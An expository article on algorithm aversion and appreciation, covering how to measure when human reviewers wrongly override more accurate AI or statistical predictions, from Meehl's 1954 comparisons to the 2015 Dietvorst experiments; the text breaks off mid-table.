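# Algorithm aversion, algorithm appreciation and the wrongful overriding of better AI judgements

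## What counts as a wrongful override, and how it is measured

In many organisations, an AI system recommends a decision and a person makes the final one. For example, a dermatologist examines a lesion after seeing a program's classification of it, or a judge reads a computed risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant. The person is there to catch the system's mistakes, but can also reverse its correct outputs. When the system is the more accurate of the two, this can happen often enough that the pair does worse than the system alone.

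Complaints that experts resist mechanical judgement go back to the 1950s, when the alternative was a simple statistical formula. Two findings, algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation, dominate the subject today. Strictly, algorithm aversion means using an algorithm less after seeing it err, even though it still beats the human alternative. A much-cited set of experiments found this in 2015. Writers also use the term loosely for any preference for human judgement over algorithmic judgement that is as good or better. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) points out that other papers cite the 2015 experiments as if they had shown this broader preference. Its own term, algorithm appreciation, means giving the same advice more weight when it seems to come from an algorithm rather than a person. In its experiments, lay people did this but professionals did not.

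Both findings are about how people treat advice. Judging whether a particular override was a mistake is a separate task that requires some record-keeping.

### Overrides and their outcomes

An override is a reviewer's decision to replace an AI output with a different judgement. A wrongful override replaces a correct output with a wrong one. Wrongful acceptance occurs when a reviewer lets a wrong output stand that they could have corrected.

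| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI output right | Correct acceptance | Wrongful override |
| AI output wrong | Wrongful acceptance, if the reviewer could have corrected it | Corrective override, if the new answer is right |

Researchers have other names for the same cells. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance, calls rejecting correct advice "under-reliance" and accepting incorrect advice "over-reliance". Automation bias, which means following an automated output without checking it against other available evidence, is one cause of wrongful acceptances.

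The "if" in the bottom right cell matters when a question has more than two possible answers, because a reviewer can then replace one wrong answer with another. Ma and Zhang (2026) account for this in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* They studied language models overriding a vote among sampled answers, but the same arithmetic applies to people overriding machines. They call a wrong-to-right change a rescue and a right-to-wrong change a regression. The change in accuracy is rescues minus regressions, divided by the number of cases, so wrong-to-wrong changes don't affect it.

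Classifying individual overrides by their outcomes is fine for record-keeping but is a poor way to assign blame. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), a paper on workers who worry about how their AI use looks to others, derives that someone who cares only about accuracy should keep their own answer only when their confidence in it exceeds the AI's accuracy. Suppose an AI system is right 90% of the time and a reviewer is, with good reason, 91% sure of the opposite answer to a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent, the reviewer has about a 53% chance of being right. Overriding is the correct decision, but about 47 out of 100 such overrides will still turn out to be wrongful.

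Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, also object to scoring by outcome, because it treats a near toss-up the same as a case where the AI was far more likely to be right. They also describe a contradiction it produces. In several experiments, people with AI help did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests they relied on it too little. Yet when researchers counted outcomes in those experiments, most of the loss came from accepted AI errors, which suggests they relied on it too much.

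A practice of overriding is wrongful on average if it leaves accuracy lower than accepting every AI output would have. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports a clear case. Participants tried to tell deceptive statements from truthful ones with the help of a model that was right about 90% of the time, and their final answers were right 76% of the time. Some of their overrides may well have corrected the model's errors, but overall, overriding lowered their accuracy by about 14 percentage points.

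### A worked example

Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no cases. The AI system is right on 90% of them, the reviewer working alone would be right on 80%, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 720 cases and both are wrong on 20. They disagree on the other 260, of which the AI is right on 180 and the reviewer on 80. If the reviewer accepts any output they agree with, the accuracy of the final decisions depends only on how they decide those 260 cases.

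| What the reviewer does in the 260 disagreements | AI errors corrected | Wrongful overrides | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts every AI output | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| Overrides a tenth, at random | 8 | 18 | 89% |
| Overrides half, at random | 40 | 90 | 85% |
| Overrides 60% of the AI's errors and 20% of its correct answers | 48 | 36 | 91.2% |
| Overrides every time | 80 | 180 | 80% |

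The reviewer who reaches 91.2% does better than the one who overrides a tenth at random, despite overriding in 84 cases rather than 26. This is because the first reviewer is more selective. Selectivity is how many times more often a reviewer overrides when the AI is wrong than when it is right, counted over cases of disagreement. For the first reviewer, it is 60% divided by 20%, or 3. Random overriding has a selectivity of 1 at any rate of overriding.

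The break-even point follows directly. Write $h$ for the share of the 80 AI errors that the reviewer overrides and $f$ for the share of the 180 correct answers. Overriding raises accuracy when $80h > 180f$, that is, when

$$\frac{h}{f} > \frac{180}{80} = 2.25.$$

With independent errors, this bar is the AI's odds of being right divided by the reviewer's odds (9 to 1 over 4 to 1), so it rises quickly as AI systems improve. If the AI is 98% accurate and the reviewer is the same, the AI is right in 196 disagreements and wrong in 16, and the bar is 196/16 = 12.25. The reviewer, who was useful when the AI was 90% accurate, still has a selectivity of 3, but would now correct about 10 errors and introduce about 39, lowering accuracy from 98% to 95%.

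Assuming that the reviewer and the AI make errors independently is also generous to the reviewer. If they tend to get the same hard cases wrong, there are fewer disagreements in which the reviewer is right. If the AI is still 90% accurate and the reviewer 80%, but they share 60 errors in 1,000 cases instead of 20, the AI is right in 140 disagreements and the reviewer in 40. The bar, which is the ratio of the two, rises from 2.25 to 3.5.

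Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on tasks that ranged from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI disagreed with the person's first answer and was right in 21% of all cases, and it disagreed and was wrong in 13%. People rejected the correct advice 66% of the time and the wrong advice 80% of the time. That is a selectivity of about 1.2, below the roughly 1.6 needed to match the accuracy of accepting every AI answer. On these rounded figures, overriding left people around 3.5 percentage points less accurate than if they had always accepted the AI's answer. This is an average over quite different tasks, and in some of the datasets people with advice beat the AI alone.

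### How often, and how well

Ma and Zhang also write their identity in a second form, which separates two things that are easy to run together:

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \text{override rate} \times (\text{rescue rate} - \text{regression rate})$$

where the last two are shares of all overrides. For the selective reviewer above, 84 overrides in 1,000 cases is a rate of 8.4%. Of these 57% were rescues and 43% regressions, and the product is the gain of 1.2 points. The bracket decides whether overriding helps or hurts, and it is positive exactly when selectivity clears the bar. The override rate scales the result up or down.

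Researchers define aversion and appreciation as tendencies to use algorithmic advice less or more, so they affect how often people override it. If two reviewers are equally bad at choosing which recommendations to override, the averse one does more damage because they override more often. Schoeffer et al. explain in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* that when people can't tell good recommendations from bad, following the AI more often raises their expected accuracy without improving their discernment. If a study reports only final accuracy, readers can't tell whether people got better at spotting the AI's errors or just followed it more.

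A common way to keep the two apart is to record the person's first answer and then compute two rates. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes this method, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for the rates. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switches to the AI's answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. Relative self-reliance is how often the person keeps their first answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong. The selective reviewer has a relative AI reliance of 0.80 and a relative self-reliance of 0.60, which gives a selectivity of 0.60/(1 − 0.80) = 3.

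Looking at the rates separately can change how a result is interpreted. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about equally often with explanations (37.7%) and without them (40.0%), and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped participants tell good advice from bad.

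How often people override and how selectively they do it aren't fully independent. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as a signal detection task, like picking out a faint tone in noise, and Berger and colleagues build on that. The approach describes reviewers by how well they tell right outputs from wrong ones and by their general leaning towards accepting or rejecting. Reviewers whose ability stays the same can still become more selective by overriding only when they feel surest.

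Under the standard version of the model, the best policy for the 60%-and-20% reviewer facing a 98% accurate AI is to override about 4% of the AI's errors and 0.2% of its correct answers. This exceeds the threshold of 12.25 but gains only about one correct answer in 5,000 cases, so accepting everything is practically as good for a reviewer of that ability.

Whether people lose more by following the AI too often or too rarely, or by poor discrimination between its right and wrong answers, seems to depend on the gap in accuracy between person and machine. Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as the probability of going with the AI when the two disagree, and split the loss into a part due to the wrong reliance level and a part due to accepting the AI in the wrong cases. They applied this to an experiment with law-school admission questions. The experiment's designers had chosen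 an AI about as accurate as the participants, who accepted its answers somewhat too often, but nearly all of the loss came from poor discrimination. The main estimate compared participants with an ideal decision-maker that had an unfair advantage, since it in effect had the right answers, but Guo and colleagues report that a more cautious estimate supported the same conclusions. With the fake hotel reviews, by contrast, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, and Berger and colleagues find that simply taking more advice would have removed the shortfall they were trying to explain.

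### When errors cost different amounts

All of this counts every error the same. Now let a missed AI error cost $k$ times as much as a wrongful override. Each correction is then worth $k$, and in the worked example overriding pays when

$$\frac{h}{f} > \frac{2.25}{k}.$$

With $k = 3$, the selectivity needed falls to 0.75, which even random overriding exceeds. The reviewer who overrides half of all disagreements at random corrects 40 errors, worth 120, and makes 90 wrongful overrides. Accuracy drops from 90% to 85%, but the overriding still does more good than harm. Against the 98% accurate AI, random overriding does more good than harm only if $k$ is above 12.25, while the reviewer with a selectivity of 3 needs a $k$ of a little over 4. That reviewer makes about four wrongful overrides for every correction, which is acceptable if a missed error means an untreated cancer and a wrongful override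 means a second scan.

The direction of an override matters because a wrongful one can cause the harm that the reviewer is there to prevent. Suppose a missed cancer does ten times as much harm as a false alarm. Changing "clear" to "suspicious" risks a false alarm to prevent a missed cancer, so $k$ is 10. Changing "suspicious" to "clear" does the opposite, so $k$ is one tenth. If the disagreements divide in the same proportions in both directions, the bar is 0.225 for changing "clear" to "suspicious" and 22.5 for the reverse. A single override rate for the whole practice would hide this difference.

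Review also takes time. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a condition for when an output is worth reviewing. Let $q$ be the probability that the output is correct, $L$ the loss from an error, $c$ the cost of a review and $r_H$ the probability that the output is wrong after review. Review lowers the expected loss only if $q < 1 - r_H - c/L$. For example, if $L = 100$, $c = 2$ and $r_H = 0.03$, review lowers the expected loss only for outputs with less than a 95% chance of being correct. Wrongful overrides raise $r_H$, so fewer outputs are worth reviewing.

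### Weight on advice

Yes-or-no decisions allow only switching or staying, and researchers often report the "switch fraction", the share of initial disagreements in which people move to the AI's answer. Much of the evidence on aversion and appreciation comes from numerical estimates instead, where people can move part of the way. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes both measures and notes that they capture how much people rely on advice, which is easier to establish than whether they should have. The one for numerical estimates is weight on advice:

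$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

If someone guesses that a person in a photograph weighs 140 pounds, receives advice of 160 and settles on 149, they have moved 9 of the 20 pounds towards the advice. Their "weight of advice" is therefore 0.45, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it.

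If you and an adviser are equally accurate, your errors are independent, and neither of you leans systematically high or low, the right weight on the advice is 0.5. Averaging lets some of the error cancel, and there is no reason to favour either estimate. When one of you is more accurate, the right weight is your error variance divided by the sum of yours and the adviser's. An adviser whose typical error is half of yours has a quarter of your variance and deserves a weight of 0.8. Logg and colleagues told some participants that their advice came from an algorithm based on the estimates of 314 people, for which the right weight is practically 1.

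People usually fall short of these norms even with human advisers. Logg and colleagues cite earlier work in which people moved only 30% to 35% of the way towards another person's estimate. Participants who heard about the 314 people gave the algorithm a weight of 0.34, compared with 0.24 for advice from one person. They showed algorithm appreciation but still greatly underused very good advice, so a low weight on an algorithm's advice is not by itself evidence of aversion.

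### What a study needs before it can blame aversion

To identify a wrongful override, a researcher has to know whether the AI was right. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites a systematic review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. People tend to see such figures as a failure, but the paper, whose corresponding author lists a company address, treats them as a record of what clinicians know about their patients. Clinicians may have private information, meaning relevant facts that the algorithm lacks. An override rate supports neither interpretation until someone checks which alerts were correct, and in some fields, such as bail decisions, researchers can observe only some of the outcomes.

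Researchers who know the correct answer can tell that an override was wrongful, but not why it happened. It may reflect aversion to algorithms or self-preference, which means discounting advice from any source, human or machine, in favour of one's own judgement. Logg and colleagues argue that experiments pitting people's own answers against an algorithm's cannot separate the two, because someone who distrusts the algorithm and someone who overrates themselves will make the same choice. Researchers can separate them by giving other participants the same advice under a human label. If people give the advice a weight of 0.30 under both labels, they are not discounting it because it came from an algorithm. If they give 0.30 to the algorithm and 0.45 to the person, that is aversion in the loose sense.

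Strict aversion is a change in behaviour after seeing errors, so the study must also vary, preferably at random, whether the reviewer has seen the AI err. Few studies do anything close to this. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how behaviour changes as people use the algorithm repeatedly. They propose separating the effect of getting help for the first time from a "habituation effect", the further change that comes from having had that help all along. Separating these effects wouldn't be enough to identify aversion, since long use also brings fatigue and better knowledge of the tool. The groups must differ in the errors they have seen. Because it can be sensible to use any adviser less after it makes a mistake, the most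 informative design also varies whether the advice is labelled as coming from a machine or a person, to see whether the same error reduces people's use of the machine's advice more.

A study could do all of this and still measure something other than distrust. *Barriers to AI Adoption* also models a worker whose evaluator can see when they follow the AI and marks them down for it. If the AI is 90% accurate and the penalty is worth 10 points of accuracy, workers who are between 80% and 90% sure of their own answer will override the AI, although they know that accepting its answer would be more accurate. If following a colleague carries no such penalty, workers will override advice labelled as the AI's more often than the same advice labelled as a colleague's, which will look like aversion. A researcher can test for this by not letting the evaluator see whose advice the worker took.

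## 1954 to 2014: Experts resist statistical prediction

Psychologists compared experts with formulas for decades before they ran experiments on how people use a formula's advice. The best-known comparison is Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, published in 1954. In what Meehl called the clinical method, someone reads a person's file, perhaps interviews them, and judges what they will do. In the statistical method, a clerk puts facts about the person into a formula or looks them up in a table. The two methods can use the same facts, even a nurse's impression of a patient, and differ only in how they combine them.

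In the earliest comparison, from 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each of 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons, such as the type of crime and the number of previous offences, and counted the favourable ones to predict whether the parole would succeed. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a collection of excerpts from the book, includes the results for two prison psychiatrists who made the same kind of prediction. When they predicted success, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, against 76% for the count. When they predicted failure, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, against 69% for the count. The count covered every man, but the psychiatrists could leave doubtful cases undecided.

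Meehl found between 16 and 20 such studies, depending on how strictly one chose them. In all but one, the statistical predictions were about as accurate as the clinicians' or more accurate. He was fairly cautious about this result because nearly all the studies covered just three outcomes (success in training, return to crime, and recovery from psychosis), some of the formulas had been tested on the same people used to build them, and little was known about how skilled the clinicians were.

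Most of these studies had the person and the formula predict separately, so nobody was overriding the formula. A study by Melton came closer to testing overriding. Fourteen counsellors predicted the first-year grades of 543 college students after interviewing each for 45 minutes to an hour. Eleven were less accurate than a formula that used only an aptitude test and the student's rank in high school. When counsellors knew the formula's prediction before making their own, they still tended to do worse than the formula. This result was only borderline significant, but it is an early sign of overriding that was wrongful on average. Seeing the statistical table did help the weaker counsellors, who then predicted about as well as the better ones.

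### Why simple formulas do well

In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that Meehl's result doesn't depend on having a well-fitted formula. His paper *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* distinguished "proper" linear models, whose weights are chosen to predict the outcome as well as possible, from "improper" ones, whose weights come from intuition or are all equal.

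His main example was admission to the University of Oregon's graduate programme in psychology. The outcome was how highly the faculty rated 111 students some years after admitting them. The predictors were an entrance test score (GRE), undergraduate grades (GPA) and the selectivity of the student's previous college. The equal-weights model just adds them up:

$$\text{score} = z_{\text{GRE}} + z_{\text{GPA}} + z_{\text{selectivity}}$$

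where each $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which the student is above or below average.

| Method | Correlation with later faculty ratings |
| --- | --- |
| Admissions committee's average rating | 0.19 |
| Fitted weights, tested on students not used to fit them | 0.38 |
| Equal weights | 0.48 |

None of these correlations is strong, and the committee's figure is weak evidence. It rests on only 23 students, because the committee's rating scale kept changing. All 23 had been admitted, so the applicants the committee rated lowest are missing, which probably makes its ratings look less predictive than they were.

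Dawes's explanation was that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining the information. He cited a study by Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded various features and rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long patients survived, but the features coded by the same doctors did when a statistical model combined them.

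More surprisingly, formulas built to predict an expert's own judgements were usually more accurate than the expert. Using such a formula in place of the expert is here called "bootstrapping". The formula is fitted to the expert's judgements and not to real outcomes, so it contains no knowledge that the expert lacks. Goldberg found that such formulas beat 26 of the 29 clinical psychologists they were modelled on at telling neurosis from psychosis. The usual explanation is that the formula applies the expert's policy consistently, while irrelevant things sway the expert from one case to the next. Dawes knew of one published exception, in which loan officers predicted bankruptcies slightly better than their formulas did (74% against 72%). A reanalysis of the same data with rescaled financial ratios mostly reversed that result.

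A reviewer who overrides a formula may have information that the formula lacks, but may also just be weighing the same facts a little differently from last time. Reviewers probably find it hard to tell which they are doing.

### How large the advantage was

Grove, Zald and colleagues reviewed 136 studies of health and human behaviour in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), the largest summary of this literature. They found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average, and substantially outperformed them in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

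Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, gave an earlier count from the same project. They counted a study as favouring one side only if the difference was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% of predictions correct. By that standard, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were about even and 8 favoured the clinician. The 8 had no obvious feature in common, such as a field or a type of clinician. Clinicians' experience and years of training made little difference to how they compared with the formula.

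The clinicians had more information than the formula in most of the studies, and never less, so the ties reflect quite poorly on them. Grove and Meehl also argued that a tie should count in the formula's favour because formulas are usually cheaper.

Still, this doesn't imply people should never override. Suppose a formula is right 60% of the time on yes-or-no cases, a reviewer is right 50% of the time, and their errors are independent. Overriding then breaks even at a selectivity of only 1.5. A reviewer with useful private information could plausibly reach that, but we can't tell how many would from comparisons of people and formulas working separately.

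### The objections and the broken leg

Experts reacted badly to these findings. Meehl's book already mentions their scepticism, and similar reactions followed for decades. Bishop and Trout give an example from the wine trade in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*. A formula predicted the auction prices of mature Bordeaux better than expert tasters did, and a journalist described the trade's reaction as "somewhere between violent and hysterical".

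Some objections were about principle. The psychologist Gordon Allport held that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of doing so. Grove and Meehl replied with the example of someone who is forced to play Russian roulette once and can choose between a revolver with one of its six chambers loaded and another with five. That person would not say the odds are irrelevant just because there is only one trial. Grove and Meehl did accept that choosing which group to use can be difficult, since one person belongs to many groups with different rates.

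Another common answer was that clinicians use both methods. Grove and Meehl pointed out that this doesn't help when the two disagree, because a dean can't both admit and reject the same applicant. Other clinicians thought the studies did not apply to them. Grove and Meehl replied that few clinicians in the studies had beaten the formula, so anyone claiming to be one of the few should produce a track record.

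The best objection came from Meehl himself. Suppose a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. You then learn that he broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast, so you should ignore the formula. Each fact like this is too rare to include in a formula, but there are many different ones, so together they could affect a sizeable share of cases.

Everyone in the dispute accepted the broken-leg example, but they disagreed about how often real cases resemble it. Grove and Meehl noted that it relies on two near certainties: anyone can see the cast, and everyone knows how a cast affects a person's plans for the evening. A parole board that releases a man because he seems to have found a new sense of purpose has neither certainty. It may be wrong about whether he has found one, and also about whether a sense of purpose keeps people out of prison.

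Grove and Meehl also argued from arithmetic. On yes-or-no predictions, a clinician and a formula can differ in accuracy only on the cases where they disagree. If clinicians were right in most of those cases, they would be more accurate overall. They generally aren't, so their departures from the formula can't generally be right more than half the time. (Grove and Meehl concluded that the departures tend to be wrong, which is a bit strong for the many studies that ended in a tie, where clinicians were presumably right in about half the disagreements.) Grove and Meehl thought people miss this because they remember the cases where overriding the formula would have corrected a mistake and forget the cases where it would have introduced one.

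But the argument covers all disagreements together, and Grove and Meehl saw that some overrides could still be good. In a hypothetical example, a clinician disagrees with a formula in 100 cases. In 20 of them, the clinician has noticed a special fact and is right 70% of the time. In the other 80, the clinician has weighed ordinary facts inconsistently and is right 40% of the time.

| Policy in the 100 disagreements | Correct decisions |
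| --- | --- |
| Override only for special facts | 62 |
| Always follow the formula | 54 |
| Always follow the clinician | 46 |
| Follow the clinician, except where there is a special fact | 38 |

The clinician does worse than the formula overall, even though the broken-leg overrides are good. The last row shows what happens if a manager persuades the clinician to stop making exceptions for special facts but leaves the ordinary inconsistency alone. Grove and Meehl warned about this possibility. They thought that if such exceptions turned out to help, clinicians should learn to follow the formula by default and set a high threshold for departing from it. They knew of no study that had tested whether the exceptions help.

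Some later evidence came from companies, where planners often adjust a computer's sales forecasts by hand. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) found that large adjustments tended to improve accuracy while small ones often reduced it, and that upward adjustments helped less often than downward ones. This is roughly what you'd expect if planners make large changes when they know something specific, make small ones out of habit, and are somewhat optimistic about sales.

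### The first experiments on use

This evidence shows that people overrode formulas when they shouldn't have, but it gives little indication of why. In 1986, Meehl suggested several reasons, including ignorance of the research, fear of losing work to cheaper staff, professional self-image and a sense that equations are dehumanising. These are plausible, but he drew them from his experience of arguing with colleagues. As Logg and colleagues point out, decades passed before researchers tested the supposed mistrust of algorithms.

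In an early study, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) found that people who knew more about a subject relied less on an algorithm's forecasts and performed worse as a result. Meehl complained about this pattern, but it may reflect people's preference for their own judgement rather than a dislike of algorithms. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites the study as an exception in a literature built mostly on anecdote.

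Later experiments compared algorithmic advice with human advice. Promberger and Baron (2006) asked participants to imagine being patients who had received a recommendation about an operation. The participants followed it more often when it came from a doctor than when it came from a computer. Logg and colleagues object that it's unclear how much weight a single doctor's recommendation deserves, and therefore whether the participants were making a mistake.

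Önkal and colleagues (2009) compared how people responded to the same forecast when it was attributed to an expert or to a statistical method. Dietvorst and colleagues count this among the studies in which people gave human input more weight. Because the forecast was the same, this is better evidence of aversion in the loose sense. But the human source was an expert, so the result may partly reflect respect for expertise rather than a preference for human forecasts in general.

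Some evidence also suggested that following an algorithm can damage a professional's reputation. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Shaffer and others in which people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a human. *Barriers to AI Adoption* models this kind of penalty.

### Evidence of the opposite fault

Other researchers found people trusting machines too much. Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998) gave participants arguments about logic problems. Logg and colleagues report that participants agreed more with an argument when it came from an "expert system", a program meant to reproduce specialist reasoning, than when the same argument came from a human. In a follow-up, Dijkstra (1999) found that the preference persisted even after participants saw the system make mistakes.

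Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) studied automation bias in a simulated flight task. Participants had a computer aid that was usually right and instruments that were always right. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and sometimes made wrongful acceptances by following its recommendations when the instruments contradicted them.

These results are compatible with the earlier ones. A pilot watching many instruments has a practical reason to let an aid do some of the checking, while a counsellor who has just spent an hour interviewing a student already has an opinion to defend. The same person could easily accept an aid in one job and resist one in another.

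The evidence on how people react to errors conflicted more directly. Dijkstra's participants still preferred the expert system after it erred, but Logg and colleagues cite 2002 work by Dzindolet and others in which people who had seen an algorithm err relied more on human judgement. The proposed explanations for aversion also led to different predictions. If people reject algorithms because equations are dehumanising, they should do so before seeing any results, but if they expect algorithms to be perfect, they might accept one at first and abandon it after a mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues wrote that very little was known about when and why people reject a better algorithm, and they set out to test the second possibility.

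## 2015: People abandon algorithms after seeing them err

Dietvorst and colleagues noted that drivers who choose a detour and lose 20 minutes will usually think little of it, but many would hesitate to follow a satnav again if it had picked the same detour. They expected people to lose trust in forecasting models in the same way, even when a person made bigger mistakes, and tested this in five experiments with 2,367 participants in all.

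### The tasks and the choice

In Studies 1, 2 and 4, participants acted as business school admissions officers. They saw eight facts about each of several real MBA students, such as test scores and essay quality, and predicted the student's percentile on a measure that combined grades, classmates' respect and later career success. In Studies 3a and 3b, they ranked US states from 1 to 50 by the number of departing airline passengers, using five facts such as the state's population rank. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts.

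Study 1 randomly assigned people to four groups. One group made 15 trial forecasts and saw how each turned out. Another watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the outcomes. A third group did both, and the control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

The other studies varied this procedure. Study 2 put all participants in the group that saw both, and it compared three payment rules. Studies 3a and 3b had ten trial forecasts and a single paid one, worth $1 if exactly right and 15 cents less for each rank of error. In Study 4, participants chose between the model's forecasts and those of someone who had taken part in Study 1.

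The model was more accurate than people in every study. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's on the MBA task and 90% to 97% larger on the airline task. But the model was not very good at the MBA task. Its estimates were off by 22 or 23 percentiles on average, and the participants' were off by 27 to 29. If the students were evenly spread, guessing the 50th percentile for every student would have given an average error of about 25, smaller than the participants' error and only slightly larger than the model's.

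### How many people chose the model

Study 3b was the largest. *Reproducing the original findings*, a reanalysis of its data, gives the number of people who made each choice.

| What participants had seen in Study 3b | Participants | Chose the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 267 | 54% |
| Their own forecasts | 261 | 60% |
| The model's forecasts | 253 | 44% |
| Both | 255 | 42% |

Seeing the model perform made people less likely to choose it, but seeing their own errors made little difference. The next table compares people who saw both forecasters with people who had not seen the model perform. All the drops except the 16-point drop among all participants in Study 3b are estimates calculated from the published significance tests. These estimates assume that about half of the participants chose the model, and would be slightly smaller if the true share were moderately higher or lower.

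| Study | Task and participants | Sample | Drop in share choosing the model | Drop, counting only those who saw the model do better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | MBA, university lab | 361 | about 40 points | about 33 points |
| 2 | MBA, university lab | 206 | no comparison group | no comparison group |
| 3a | Airline, online | 410 | about 13 points | about 10 points |
| 3b | Airline, online | 1,036 | 16 points | about 12 points |
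| 4 | MBA, university lab | 354 | about 24 points | about 17 points |

The last column matters because some people had a good reason to prefer the human. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both forecasters, and 610 of them saw the model do better (82%, though the paper gives 83%). In Study 1, 29 of the 90 people who saw both did not see the model do better, so it was reasonable for them to bet on themselves. Leaving such people out makes the drop smaller in every study, but it remains statistically significant in all except Study 3a (p = 0.11).

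Dietvorst and colleagues had got some weaker results in similar studies before Study 3a, and they ran Study 3b, with more than twice as many people, to make sure that Study 3a was not a fluke. The airline effect seems real, but it is much smaller than the effect in Study 1, which is the one people tend to remember.

Strict aversion also explains only part of the costly behaviour. In Study 3b, 57% of the people who had seen the model perform bet on themselves, but so did 43% of those who had not. If seeing the model's errors only ever pushed people away from it, about three quarters of those who rejected the model after seeing it would have rejected it regardless, and strict aversion would account for the other quarter.

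People's preference for their own judgement probably explains some of the rest. In Study 2, people were less likely to choose the model when a lenient payment rule rewarded any forecast within 20 percentiles. Under this rule, they were more confident in themselves but no less confident in the model. People also seemed more willing to bet on the model when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts (Study 4) than when it was their own (Study 1), though this compares two separate experiments.

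### Confidence in the model and in people

Participants also rated their confidence in the model's forecasts and in their own from 1 to 5. In Study 1, average confidence in the model was 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model forecast. Confidence in their own forecasts hardly differed between these groups (2.70 and 2.60), and making trial forecasts did not significantly reduce it.

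In all four studies that varied whether participants saw the model perform, those who saw it had less confidence in it. Seeing the human's performance lowered confidence in the human only in Study 4, where the human was someone other than the participant. People may be more forgiving of their own errors than of a stranger's, which would explain part of the asymmetry by how people judge themselves rather than how they judge machines.

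People who had seen the model forecast had less confidence in it, but their estimates of its accuracy were more realistic. In Study 1, they thought it would land within 5 percentiles of the truth 28% of the time, while the control group thought 47%. The actual figure was about 18%. People who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own overestimated themselves by more than that, expecting to be that close 32% of the time when the actual figure was about 14%.

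The same people put the model at 37%, so on average they still thought it was slightly better than they were. Their estimated gap of 5 points was close to the real gap of about 4. In Study 3b, people who had seen both were still more confident in the model than in themselves (3.36 against 2.90), but 58% bet on themselves. Across the studies, most people who had equal confidence in the two chose the human.

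A loss of confidence can't be the whole explanation. Dietvorst and colleagues found that lower confidence in the model statistically accounted for part of the effect on people's choices, but they collected all the ratings after the choice. Some participants may have rated the model lower to justify the choice they had already made.

### Perfection and learning

Study 3b counts against an old explanation, that people want perfect forecasts and believe only a human can deliver them. Every group thought the model was more likely than they were to get a state exactly right. Even among the individuals who thought this, seeing the model perform cut the share choosing it from 63% to 55%.

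A slightly different idea is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect, so ordinary errors shock them. Expectations were high in Study 3b, where the control group thought the model would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right. It actually got 6 right. People who had watched the model perform expected about 15.

But the control group also expected people to get 17 states exactly right (the real figure was 2), while the other groups expected only 8 or 9. Expectations of both forecasters therefore fell by about half. By this measure, participants weren't proportionally harsher on the machine. Their expectations of it fell by more states because they started higher.

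In Studies 2 to 4, participants also rated the model as better at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently, and humans as better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If you believe that only people improve, it makes sense to treat a person's error as temporary and a model's as permanent. But this was a poor reason for participants in Study 1 to bet on their own forecasts, because they got no feedback during the ten paid forecasts and so had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

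These ratings were exploratory and don't show that the belief caused the choices, but *Willingness to Use Algorithms Varies with Social Information* cites later work in which whether people thought an algorithm learned from its mistakes affected their aversion to it.

### Diminishing sensitivity to error

In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) reported nine studies with 4,820 participants and found that each extra unit of error bothers people less than the one before. For example, the difference between an exact forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger than the difference between being off by 10 and off by 12 (*What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, University of Chicago Booth School of Business). They proposed that this could explain why people reject algorithms, even if people have no special attitude to machines.

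Someone who feels this way will take risks for a chance of being exactly right. Suppose the penalty they feel is the square root of the error, and they compare a steady model with a more erratic person on two tasks.

| Task | Forecaster | Error | Average error | Average felt penalty |
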